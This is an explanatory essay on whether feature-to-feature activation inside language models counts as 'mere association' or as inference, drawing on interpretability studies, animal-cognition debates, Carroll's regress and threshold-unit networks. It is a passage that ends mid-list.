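# The "mere association" objection and the reply that all neural inference is implemented associatively

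## What it means for one concept to activate another in a language model

In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, researchers can observe internal activity that stands for one concept causing activity that stands for another. In the best-known case, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" helps to produce the answer "Austin". The "mere association" objection is that such links are statistical associations, like the one that makes people think of pepper when they hear "salt", and are not evidence of reasoning. Defenders reply that brains also work by passing activity along learned connections, so association at that level cannot rule out reasoning. Judging between these positions requires knowing roughly what happens inside a model and what "association" means, since the word has at least four senses.

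### Units, weights and layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time. It consists of a very large number of simple units, or neurons. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of other units. It multiplies each of those activations by a fixed number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Activity in one unit raises activity in another if the weight of the connection is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

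The weights start out random. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and a training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The model learns that Dallas is in Texas, without anyone writing in a rule, because that fact helps to predict text about Dallas.

Current models are transformers, which stack their units in layers. Each layer has two working parts, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe in outline. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the last position in a sentence can fetch what an earlier one holds, somewhat like a lookup in memory. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within a single position. Both parts add their output to the residual stream,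 a long list of numbers that each position carries from layer to layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the stream as a running sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ the output of attention in that layer and mᵢ the output of the MLP. A single MLP neuron adds one fixed vector (a list of numbers), multiplied by its current activation, to the sum (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron in a later layer responds if its incoming weights match what earlier neurons have added. This is how one thing activates another at the lowest level.

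### Features

A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers interpret as representing a concept. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but for years most researchers thought single neurons were unsuitable because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. On that view, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of activity across many neurons.

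Researchers find such directions by training a second network to re-express the original network's activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features. They labelled a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the labels are human judgements and sometimes rough.

Several studies in 2026 returned to single neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect account, roughly as small a set as learned features required. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured them at the output of the MLP, where the contributions of separate neurons are already mixed. Measuring the activations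 themselves gave sets about a hundred times smaller. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. They could use a description to predict, with 95% accuracy against random text, whether the neuron would fire in a given passage.

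Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Cammarata gives the boldest estimate in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that roughly 90% of neurons in another Qwen model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The argument about association depends little on whether neurons or learned features prove more useful, but neurons have one advantage as evidence because they are part of the model itself, whereas learned features are part of an approximation of it.

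With either kind, "A activates B" is a causal claim, and researchers can put a number on it. Arora and colleagues multiply the activation of A by the rate at which B changes when A changes:

strength of the link from A to B = activation of A × (∂B/∂A)

Researchers compute the link between two features with the attention pattern and the other nonlinear parts of the network frozen at the values they had on a particular sentence. The result therefore applies only to that sentence, and the same two features may be linked differently in another.

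### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. This is a two-hop question because a person would answer it by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have stored the whole answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

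To find out which, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*. They put learned features in place of the model's MLP neurons and kept the attention pattern that the original model had produced on this sentence. Since the features reproduce the original activity imperfectly, they added correction terms to make up the difference. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, removed the features and links that made little difference, and grouped by hand those that played a similar part. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features drove which on the way to one particular output token. Beside features for the words "Dallas" and "state", it contained four groups:

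- "Capital" features. Some fire on the English word itself. Others are more general, such as one that responds to phrases meaning "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.
- "Texas" features. Each belongs to some particular Texan context (law and government in the state, for example), and none is specific to Dallas or to Austin.
- "Say a capital" features, which raise the probability of outputting the name of some capital city.
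- "Say Austin" features, which raise the probability of that one word. One of them fires on text about landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers placed it here because of its effect on the output.

The "Dallas" features, with some contribution from "state", activate "Texas", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs "genuine two-step reasoning" alongside this shortcut.

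The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers intervened on the internal activity of the original model. They first set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. So the two strands are fairly independent until they reach the answer.

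Then they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which "California" features became active. When they ran the Dallas sentence again, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on those "California" features, and the model now answered "Sacramento". Four other replacements, from sentences about another state, a province, a country and an empire, worked the same way.

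| City in the other sentence | Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had simply stored "Austin" as the continuation of the sentence. The word "Dallas" and its direct link to "Austin" were still present, yet the answer changed to match the state that the researchers had put in. However, the experiment does not measure what the direct link could do on its own, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features to minus twice their normal value, which probably counts against "Austin" more heavily than the mere absence of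 Texas would. The three replacements that were not US states also needed a much stronger push, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism used for the original sentence.

Arora and colleagues found much the same circuit in a different model using neurons alone. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they traced 257 neurons that mattered to the Dallas question and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" again produced the capitals of other states. Some of the labels are loose, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

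Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the sentences they tried. The published cases are successes, which they offer only as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular example. Because the method takes the attention pattern as given, the graph shows what information reached the last word of the sentence but not why attention moved it there. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the way they intervene guarantees certain effects on features in the earlier layers. A chain of several links in the graph may not exist in the real model. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which are what make the Dallas case persuasive. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to break models down completely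 into such parts, towards work with more immediate uses in safety.

### Four meanings of "association"

A critic can accept all these findings and still object to the word "reasoning", arguing that the researchers traced association. The word "association" has acquired several meanings in philosophy and psychology, from Locke and Hume through Pavlov to the neural networks of the 1980s. Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) distinguish four of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Associationist Theories of Thought*.

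Association can mean a kind of learning in which two things occur together in someone's experience, and afterwards the thought of one tends to bring up the thought of the other. For example, a person who once got sick after eating a certain fish feels queasy at the smell of it. Hume held that nearness in space or time, resemblance, and cause and effect could all create such a tie. Later theories added the consequences of an action, and many now include learning from prediction error, in which a tie grows stronger or weaker depending on how wrong an expectation was.

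An association is a kind of mental structure. In the standard example, someone has the associative structure salt/pepper if activating either concept activates the other with no mental state in between, such as a rule to think of pepper. The structure does not attribute any property to salt or pepper. Similarly, a link between "green" and "toucan" makes one idea call up the other, whereas the thought that a certain toucan is green attributes a colour to a bird and can be true or false. Argument does not change associative structures, and an offer of $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would not break the link.

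Psychologists often model the links between concepts as a network through which activation spreads, as Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed in 1975. They can map the network by asking people whether a string of letters is a word. People who have just seen "mouse" recognise "cursor" or "rodent" faster than "toaster", which suggests that "mouse" has already partly activated "cursor" and "rodent". This resembles the way "Dallas" activates "Texas" in a language model, and the resemblance gives the objection much of its force.

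In one sense, association is a kind of transition between thoughts. Mandelbaum and Millière imagine a person who thinks that the coffee shop is cold and then that Russia should annex Idaho, because that person associates Idaho with cold. Neither thought supports the other. An inference, by contrast, depends on how the premises bear on the conclusion. For example, someone who believes that the shop closes if it snows, and sees that it is snowing, concludes that the shop will close. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses, which comes from the computational theory of mind, the form of the premises is enough for that inference, whatever they are about.

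The last sense is associative implementation, which a system has if it consists of units that excite and inhibit one another through weighted connections, whatever it uses them to do. An everyday example is the small neural network that reads handwritten digits on a phone.

The four don't have to occur together, though theorists who hoped to explain the whole mind by association wanted them all. A child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home may learn, just from the repeated pairing, that if his father is home, dinner will come soon. This learning is associative, but it produces a conditional belief with the structure of a proposition. An associative structure could also exist without being learned, if the link were present from birth.

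An associative structure can also exist without being used. The same cook who strongly associates salt with pepper can infer from a recipe and a bare shelf that it is time to buy salt, without using that association. Transitions are less independent than the other three, because an associative transition needs a link to follow. But the thoughts it connects can be complete propositions, as in the Idaho case, and the link need not be learned or implemented in a network. A programmer could type a table of paired words into an ordinary computer program and have it move from sentence to sentence by following the pairs.

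Implementation is the easiest to separate from the rest. An engineer can set a unit's weights by hand so that it fires only when both of its inputs fire, and the unit then computes a logical "and" without having learned anything. Larger networks of units can carry out the rule-governed symbol processing of a classical computer. Many people who hold that thought is computation over symbols also believe that the brain is such a network, and they see no conflict between the two beliefs.

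Tracing a link from one feature to another is more informative about some of these four senses than others. A language model has an associative implementation because it is built from units and weights, which was known before the Dallas experiment. Its training counts as associative learning if that term includes learning from prediction error, but an attribution graph shows only the finished links, not how they arose. The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" looks most like an associative structure, though an imperfect one. Thinking of salt brings pepper to mind about as readily as the reverse, other things being equal, whereas activity in a model runs only from earlier layers to later ones. "Austin" also depended on "Texas" and "say a capital" together, although activation from two concepts can meet at a third in psychologists' networks as well.

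The objection depends on a stronger claim than any of these, that the step from Dallas to Austin is an associative transition, one that happens because of the links and not because of how the two facts bear on the answer. Which of the four does a link between features show, and does that settle anything about the step?

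## The objection that activation between concepts is only association

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs as follows:

1. Interpretability research shows that activity in one feature raises activity in another.
2. The link between them exists because the two concepts occurred together in the training text.
3. A step that happens because of such a link is association.
4. Association is not inference.
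5. So the links between features do not show that the model reasons.

The conclusion is modest. A model might still reason, but nobody could learn that it does by tracing one feature to the next.

### Where "association" changes its meaning

Premise 1 summarises the experiments, and both sides can accept most of it, although Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. A bigger problem is that the word "raises" describes only single links between concepts. In the Dallas sentence, "Texas" and "say a capital" together produced "Austin", after attention had already brought the relevant information to the last word. A list of single links leaves out this combination, which is where any reasoning would occur.

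Premise 2 is about how the link formed, and texts that mention Dallas near Texas are surely part of the reason it exists. But Dallas also appears near "Cowboys", "airport" and "the", and training strengthens a connection only as far as that improves the model's predictions. Older methods stayed much closer to co-occurrence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes one that represents a phrase by averaging the vectors of its words, and so can't tell "a law book" from "a book law". Some features also don't correspond to anything in the text that could have appeared near other words. The "say a capital" feature, for example, is a tendency to produce a certain kind of word. Chatbots also go through further training in which people rank the model's responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide more changes to the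 weights.

Even so, premise 2 is roughly true if it means that the link came from associative learning, in the broad sense that includes learning from error and reward.

The inference in premise 3 fails because how the model acquired the link doesn't establish what kind of step the link now supports. A pupil who learned long division through months of drill and correction is still dividing when they work with two new numbers. Premise 4 is true by definition if "association" means an associative transition, but much less obvious if it means anything weaker. The table compares the two premises on three readings of "association".

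| Reading of "association" | Premise 3: a step that happens because of the link is association | Premise 4: association is not inference |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever associative learning produces | True, if learning from error and reward counts | Doubtful, because the pupil's division came from such learning |
| Activity passing along weighted connections | True of every step in any neural network | Doubtful, because such connections may be able to carry out inference |
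| A step that happens because of the link and not because of how the premises bear on the conclusion | Premises 1 and 2 do not establish it | True |

No single reading of "association" supports both premises, so the argument works only if the word changes meaning between them. A critic can repair it by using the last reading in both. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about mechanism, that the model gets from Dallas to Austin because of the links alone, regardless of how the two facts bear on the answer. That may well be true of some steps in some models, but the critic needs evidence for it, and showing that a link exists or that it came from text is not enough.

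### "Mere association" in the study of animals

Psychologists who study animals had a very similar argument before large language models existed, and the phrase "mere association" is familiar from their debates. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, traces the problem back to antiquity. In one ancient story, the philosopher Chrysippus's dog reaches a three-way fork, sniffs two of the roads and runs straight down the third. The dog may have reasoned by elimination, or something simpler may explain its behavior.

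In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan laid down a rule for interpreting animal behaviour, which psychologists call Morgan's Canon. It says that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. In conditioning, an animal learns that one event follows another, or that an action brings a reward. Conditioning became the usual "lower" explanation after the behaviourists had studied it in detail. A researcher who wants to claim that a bird plans its breakfast, or that a rat has a mental map of a maze, must first rule out conditioning.

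Buckner argues that researchers should consider association first because it is everywhere. Experimenters have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, fruit flies, and even rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, while cognition is supposed to be rarer and to require special neural machinery. Association is therefore always a possible explanation, and a careful researcher checks it. People often defend putting association first on the grounds that it is simpler, but Buckner points out that they rarely specify what they mean by simplicity, and thinks that the philosopher Elliott Sober has refuted the standard versions of this defence. Buckner also adopts Sober's reading of "higher", on which one mechanism is higher than another if it makes possible everything the other does and more. If an animal has a fair chance to show the extra abilities and never does, that counts against the higher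 mechanism.

To apply the rule, researchers need to tell the two kinds of process apart. Some use what Buckner calls model-based criteria, which classify a process as cognitive if the scientist's model of it is made of rules and propositions, and as associative if the model is made of nodes and links. But a scientist can write almost any model either way. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which describes how cues compete during conditioning, is a standard associative model, yet two researchers later expressed it as rules and symbols in the programming language Prolog.

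Others use criteria based on what the animal can do. In a well-known test of transitive inference, an experimenter trains an animal on four pairs of items, rewarding the choice of A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The animal then sees B and D together for the first time. Both have brought a reward equally often, so a preference for B suggests that the animal has put the items in order. Monkeys, rats and pigeons have passed this test. In 1991, however, researchers working with pigeons proposed that B gains some value just from having appeared beside A, which always brought a reward. An associative model that includes this effect could also produce the preference for B.

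As models of this kind multiplied, some prominent researchers began to argue for dropping the distinction between associative and cognitive processes. One model that was hard to classify was the extended comparator hypothesis, which Buckner explains in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* using an effect called backward blocking. Suppose an animal learns that a light and a tone together bring food, and later the light alone brings food. The animal then responds less to the tone, as if it had worked out that the light was the cause all along, even though the later trials didn't include the tone. The extended comparator hypothesis can account for an even more complicated version of this effect by comparing associations with one another. It seems associative because it starts from events that occur close together in space and time, but it also seems cognitive because it involves the kind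 of structured processing that associationists had traditionally avoided.

Buckner states the resulting crisis as an argument. Cognitive and associative explanations exclude each other, and associative models will very probably explain all behaviour in the end. If cognition explains no behaviour, it doesn't exist, so cognition very probably doesn't exist. Buckner thinks the argument fails because researchers use "associative" for a process in the animal when they treat it as excluding cognition, but for a style of model when they predict that it will explain everything. A model made of nodes and links may accurately describe a cognitive process at a lower level. The practical question about the pigeons is then whether value transfer is an alternative to putting the items in order or a description of how a brain does it.

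The objection to language models moves from one claim to another in much the same way, but the weighted connections in a language model are real parts of it, not just a scientist's notation. The critic may therefore be confusing the parts with the process they carry out, but isn't confusing a description with the thing described.

### Whether association should be the default for a language model

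Buckner's reason for checking association first carries over in part. Large language models can repeat stored text, much as almost any animal can be conditioned. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest an AI version of Morgan's Canon in which the explanation to rule out is memory lookup. Their model of memory lookup is "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a perfect conversation by retrieving answers that a large team has prepared for anything a judge might ask. The worry is realistic, since neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn, and lawsuits have documented chatbots reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. Anyone who thinks a model reasoned its way to an answer should first find out whether it had stored the answer. In the Dallas case, the researchers checked this by replacing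 Texas with another state.

New discoveries by models count strongly against the idea that they only repeat stored text. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the exponential time hypothesis of 1999, there is some fixed c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and so did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a faster algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, along with a proof that a computer can check. Nobody had found such an algorithm before, so the model can't have copied it from its training text. But the algorithm doesn't show how the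 model found it. The model might have carried out long chains of inference, recombined familiar techniques until something worked, or both. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thought process.

So it is reasonable to check for memory lookup by default, but not to demand that researchers rule out association in the sense of activity passing along weighted connections. Every step in a neural network involves such connections, so no experiment could exclude this kind of association, which makes it useless as a null hypothesis.

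It is also unclear whether researchers should prefer an associative explanation whenever they can produce one, as Buckner says they do in animal research. That preference made some sense when they had reason to think cognition was rare among animals and had to rely mainly on behaviour. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how common inference is among trained networks, and researchers can intervene on a model's internal states to see which of two explanations is right.

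The history of the transitive inference test should make both sides careful about drawing conclusions from behaviour alone. Psychologists valued the test because it distinguished between two particular explanations. Buckner argues that once a revised associative model could pass it, the test lost that justification, and success on it established little in either direction. The same can happen to a reasoning benchmark. A useful default explanation for a language model therefore has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, such as "the model stored this answer" or "this feature responds to certain words".

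### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

The critics' best evidence comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether features labelled as "reasoning features" respond to particular words. Several research teams had identified such features by comparing a model's activity on text in which someone reasons step by step with its activity on other text, then selecting the features that differed most. But step-by-step reasoning also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so the features could be responding to those words.

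They begin with a mathematical reason to suspect the words. A sparse autoencoder is the second network, described earlier, that researchers train to find features. Suppose that a model's activity h on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction v₁. The second is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and g spreads it at random over k − 1 further directions. The numbers a and b set the strength of each part. To keep most features inactive, the method puts a cost λ on activity, and in this simple case the effect is to drop any direction that contributes less than λ/2. Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the varied part survives on average, measured by its squared length:

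surviving amount ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

b² is the average amount before the cut, and u is the ratio of the cut-off to the typical contribution of a single direction. If u is 1, up to 48% of the varied part can survive. If the same activity is spread over nine times as many directions, u rises to 3 and the limit falls to about 0.3%. The cue is much easier to keep because all of it lies in one direction. Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, since real autoencoders are more complicated.

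They then studied six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The reasoning text was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or reasoned answers to general questions, and the comparison text came from the web. In each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text.

In the first experiment, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated a feature, usually three, into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active, although they had added no reasoning. These figures include features on which the words had only a small effect. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features in each of the 14 combinations that involve the study's three main models.

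The remaining features might have been responding to something deeper, so Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them in a second experiment. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and then write counterexamples. These were either passages without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but left the feature almost inactive. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

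In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues also strongly amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, while the model answered test questions.

| Amplified feature | Competition mathematics (26.7% without steering) | Graduate-level science (37.9% without steering) |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues' abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. The science questions have four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and steering probably disrupted the model's output in general. Amplifying the features didn't improve the answers, but the losses aren't evidence that the features play no part in the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable sign either way.

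The study gives good reason to distrust any claim that a particular feature is the model's reasoning if the claim rests only on comparing two kinds of text. It supports the general objection less strongly. In the activation experiments, the models read short pieces of someone else's reasoning rather than working out their own answers. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that some features mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning. Their criteria are also strict, and an opponent with ten rounds might find counterexamples even to a feature for something undisputed, such as Texas.

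The evidence for two-step reasoning in the Dallas experiment comes from how features for things like Texas and capital cities combine, and from what happened when the researchers replaced one of them. It doesn't depend on finding a feature that represents reasoning. A pocket calculator adds without any part that represents the idea of addition, and if a language model reasons, it may likewise do so without a feature for reasoning.

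### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner charge arguments of this general type with the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system can't have a cognitive capacity just because its operations can be described in less abstract and more deflationary terms. Critics commit it if they argue that a language model can't reason because it only does linear algebra, or only predicts the next token. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, and it still produces harmony. Likewise, one can describe everything in a brain as neurons firing. According to Millière and Buckner, such an argument is valid only if it comes with evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the capacity.

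The objection is an example of this fallacy when "association" means activity passing along weighted connections. "It is only features activating features" then describes the model's parts, like the remark about the hammers. To conclude that the process isn't inference, the critic would have to show that no arrangement of such parts can carry out an inference.

Exposing the fallacy is not evidence that a given model reasons. Millière and Buckner agree that this needs separate evidence. They argue that a model's architecture, training objective, size and data often can't settle what it can do, and that philosophers should look at experiments on how trained models behave and work internally.

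Some critics also have a better argument than the one about parts. Hume and his successors offered association as an account of thinking itself, at the same level as inference, and a critic may mean the word in that sense. Such a critic suspects that a language model gets from Dallas to Austin only because it has learned those particular links, and that it would fail with a city and a state it had just read about for the first time. This suspicion involves no fallacy and might be correct, and researchers can check it by giving the model such an example.

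## The reply that inference can be carried out by associative mechanisms

Two arguments support the reply. The first starts from the human brain, which reasons even though it seems to consist only of cells and their connections. The second, which applies to any reasoner regardless of what it is made of, starts from a puzzle about logic that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

### The argument from brains

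1. People sometimes infer.
2. They do so with their brains.
3. A brain is a network of cells that excite and inhibit one another through connections of varying strength, and experience shapes those strengths.
4. So at least one network with an associative implementation can infer.
5. So an associative implementation does not prevent a system from inferring.

A critic who denies premise 1 also gives up the contrast between people, who reason, and language models, which supposedly only associate. Premise 3 is more open to dispute. Gallistel and King argue that the brain is not an associative device, based on evidence about how brains store information. But their objection is empirical rather than logical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

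Ordinary computers support the same conclusion without any premise about brains. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, cite the VAX, a common computer of the time. Electrically, a VAX is a network in which excitation spreads until it changes the state of threshold-like elements. At the level where it handles symbols, it is a conventional computer that follows a program. It would be odd to say that a VAX running a logic program can't apply rules because its circuits only switch one another on and off. The VAX is a less complete example than the brain in one respect, because engineers, not experience, determined its connections.

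Fodor and Pylyshyn also use the VAX to argue that we can learn very little about how people reason from facts about neurons, because the higher levels of a system rarely resemble the lower ones. The Roman poet Lucretius wrongly assumed such a resemblance when he supposed that hooks and eyes hold atoms together. So a defender can't cite the resemblance between a language model's units and neurons as evidence that the model reasons.

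The argument from brains also has a gap. Neurons may only implement thought, but when "Dallas" activates "Texas", one concept activates another, which is the kind of step Hume's theory of association described. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that even if the brain's cells form an associative network, it remains an open question whether thoughts do. A critic can therefore accept the argument from brains and still say that the direct activation of one concept by another is association.

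### Carroll's regress

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines a conversation about a simple proof in geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C down, but it can still ask why it should accept Z given these three premises. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that he needs E. When the narrator returns months later, they have reached 1,001 steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

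The piece drew no published replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Carroll draws no moral from the story, which is about what obliges someone to accept a conclusion. It can be turned into an argument about how thinking works:

1. Suppose that before every step a reasoner had to consult a further premise, which states that the step is allowed.
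2. Applying that premise would be another step, so it would require another premise, and so on without end.
3. A finite reasoner would then never reach a conclusion.
4. People do reach conclusions.
5. So they take some steps without consulting a further premise. Accepting the premises simply causes them to accept the conclusion.

Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about computers. A computer can store its program in memory and read it line by line, but the operations that read and execute each line must be wired in. An engineer can even wire in the whole program, so that the machine follows rules it doesn't represent anywhere.

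This matters for the Dallas case because a critic might object that the model never consults a rule about states and their capitals, and that "Texas" and "say a capital" just push it towards "Austin". But a person who did consult such a rule would still have to get from the rule to the answer, and at some point they would have to take that step without consulting another rule. Unlike the argument from brains, this argument applies to steps between representations.

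However, a step can be simply caused without being associative. The two are easy to confuse because psychologists define an associative link as one that works with no mental state in between, and a wired-in inference also works that way. They differ in what triggers the step. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, the machine writes P. It does this without looking up a rule, so the step is simply caused, but it would do the same with an expression it had never processed, since only the form matters. An association between two particular thoughts doesn't extend to new ones in this way.

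The same person can take the same step first by inference and later by association. Modus ponens is the rule that allows someone to conclude q from p and "if p then q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who draws a particular conclusion by modus ponens so often that the premises eventually bring it to mind by association. The sequence of thoughts is the same in both cases, with nothing between premises and conclusion. Directness is therefore not a sign of association, so although Carroll's regress shows that every reasoner takes some direct steps, it doesn't show that inference is built out of associations.

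### A network for one step of modus ponens

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires if its total input reaches a threshold. They proved that networks of these units can compute any logical function (Millière 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*).

Let p be "it is snowing" and q be "the shop will close". One unit stands for p, another for the conditional "if p then q", and a third for q. Both connections to the third unit have a weight of 1, and its threshold is 2:

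the unit for q fires if (1 × activity of "p") + (1 × activity of "if p then q") ≥ 2

A unit's activity is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. For a plain association between snow (p) and closed shops (q), the unit for q needs only a threshold of 1 and one connection, from the unit for p, with a weight of 1.

| "p" | "if p then q" | Total input with two premises | Does q fire with two premises? | Does q fire by plain association? |
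|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no | no |
| on | off | 1 | no | yes |
| off | on | 1 | no | no |
| on | on | 2 | yes | yes |

The networks differ only when it is snowing and nothing suggests that snow closes the shop. In that case the association still produces q, but the network with two premises doesn't. If someone learns that the shop now stays open in all weathers, the conditional in that network switches off, and q switches off too. Both networks consist of the same kind of part, and in both, one representation activates another directly.

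The wiring of the larger network doesn't show that it reasons. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the labels on such a diagram play no part in how the network runs. The unit called "if p then q" has no parts that stand for p or q. If its designer renamed the inputs "light" and "tone" and the output "food", the same wiring would describe an animal that expects food only when a light and a tone occur together. Associationists can explain that expectation with Pearce's 1987 proposal that animals represent a whole combination of stimuli and associate the combination with an outcome. Whether the "if p then q" unit stands for a conditional depends on what switches it on and off and on how the rest of the system uses it, and the wiring of these three units doesn't settle that.

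The network is also limited to a single case. It can't conclude that the bus will be late from "the road is icy" and "if the road is icy, the bus will be late". Adding connections alone doesn't solve this. Suppose r is "the owner is ill", and the unit for q also receives input from "r" and from "if r then q". If it is snowing and the owner is ill, "p" and "r" together reach the threshold of 2, and the unit for q fires even if neither conditional is active. Each conditional needs its own unit to combine it with the right fact, so 1,000 propositions would require 999,000 of these units to cover every conditional that connects one proposition to another.

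So the network makes a content-specific transition, which works only for the contents it was built for. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that nothing stops networks of labelled nodes from having strange gaps. Such a network could derive P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or could even derive conjuncts only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

Threshold units can avoid this if someone arranges them differently. Suppose that each proposition has a code of 20 ones and zeros, and that a row of 20 units can hold any code. One row holds a fact, and two more hold the "if" part and the "then" part of a conditional. The rest of the network works in three stages:

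1. At each of the 20 positions, three units check whether the fact and the "if" part match. One fires if both are on, another (with negative weights) fires if both are off, and the third fires if either of those does.
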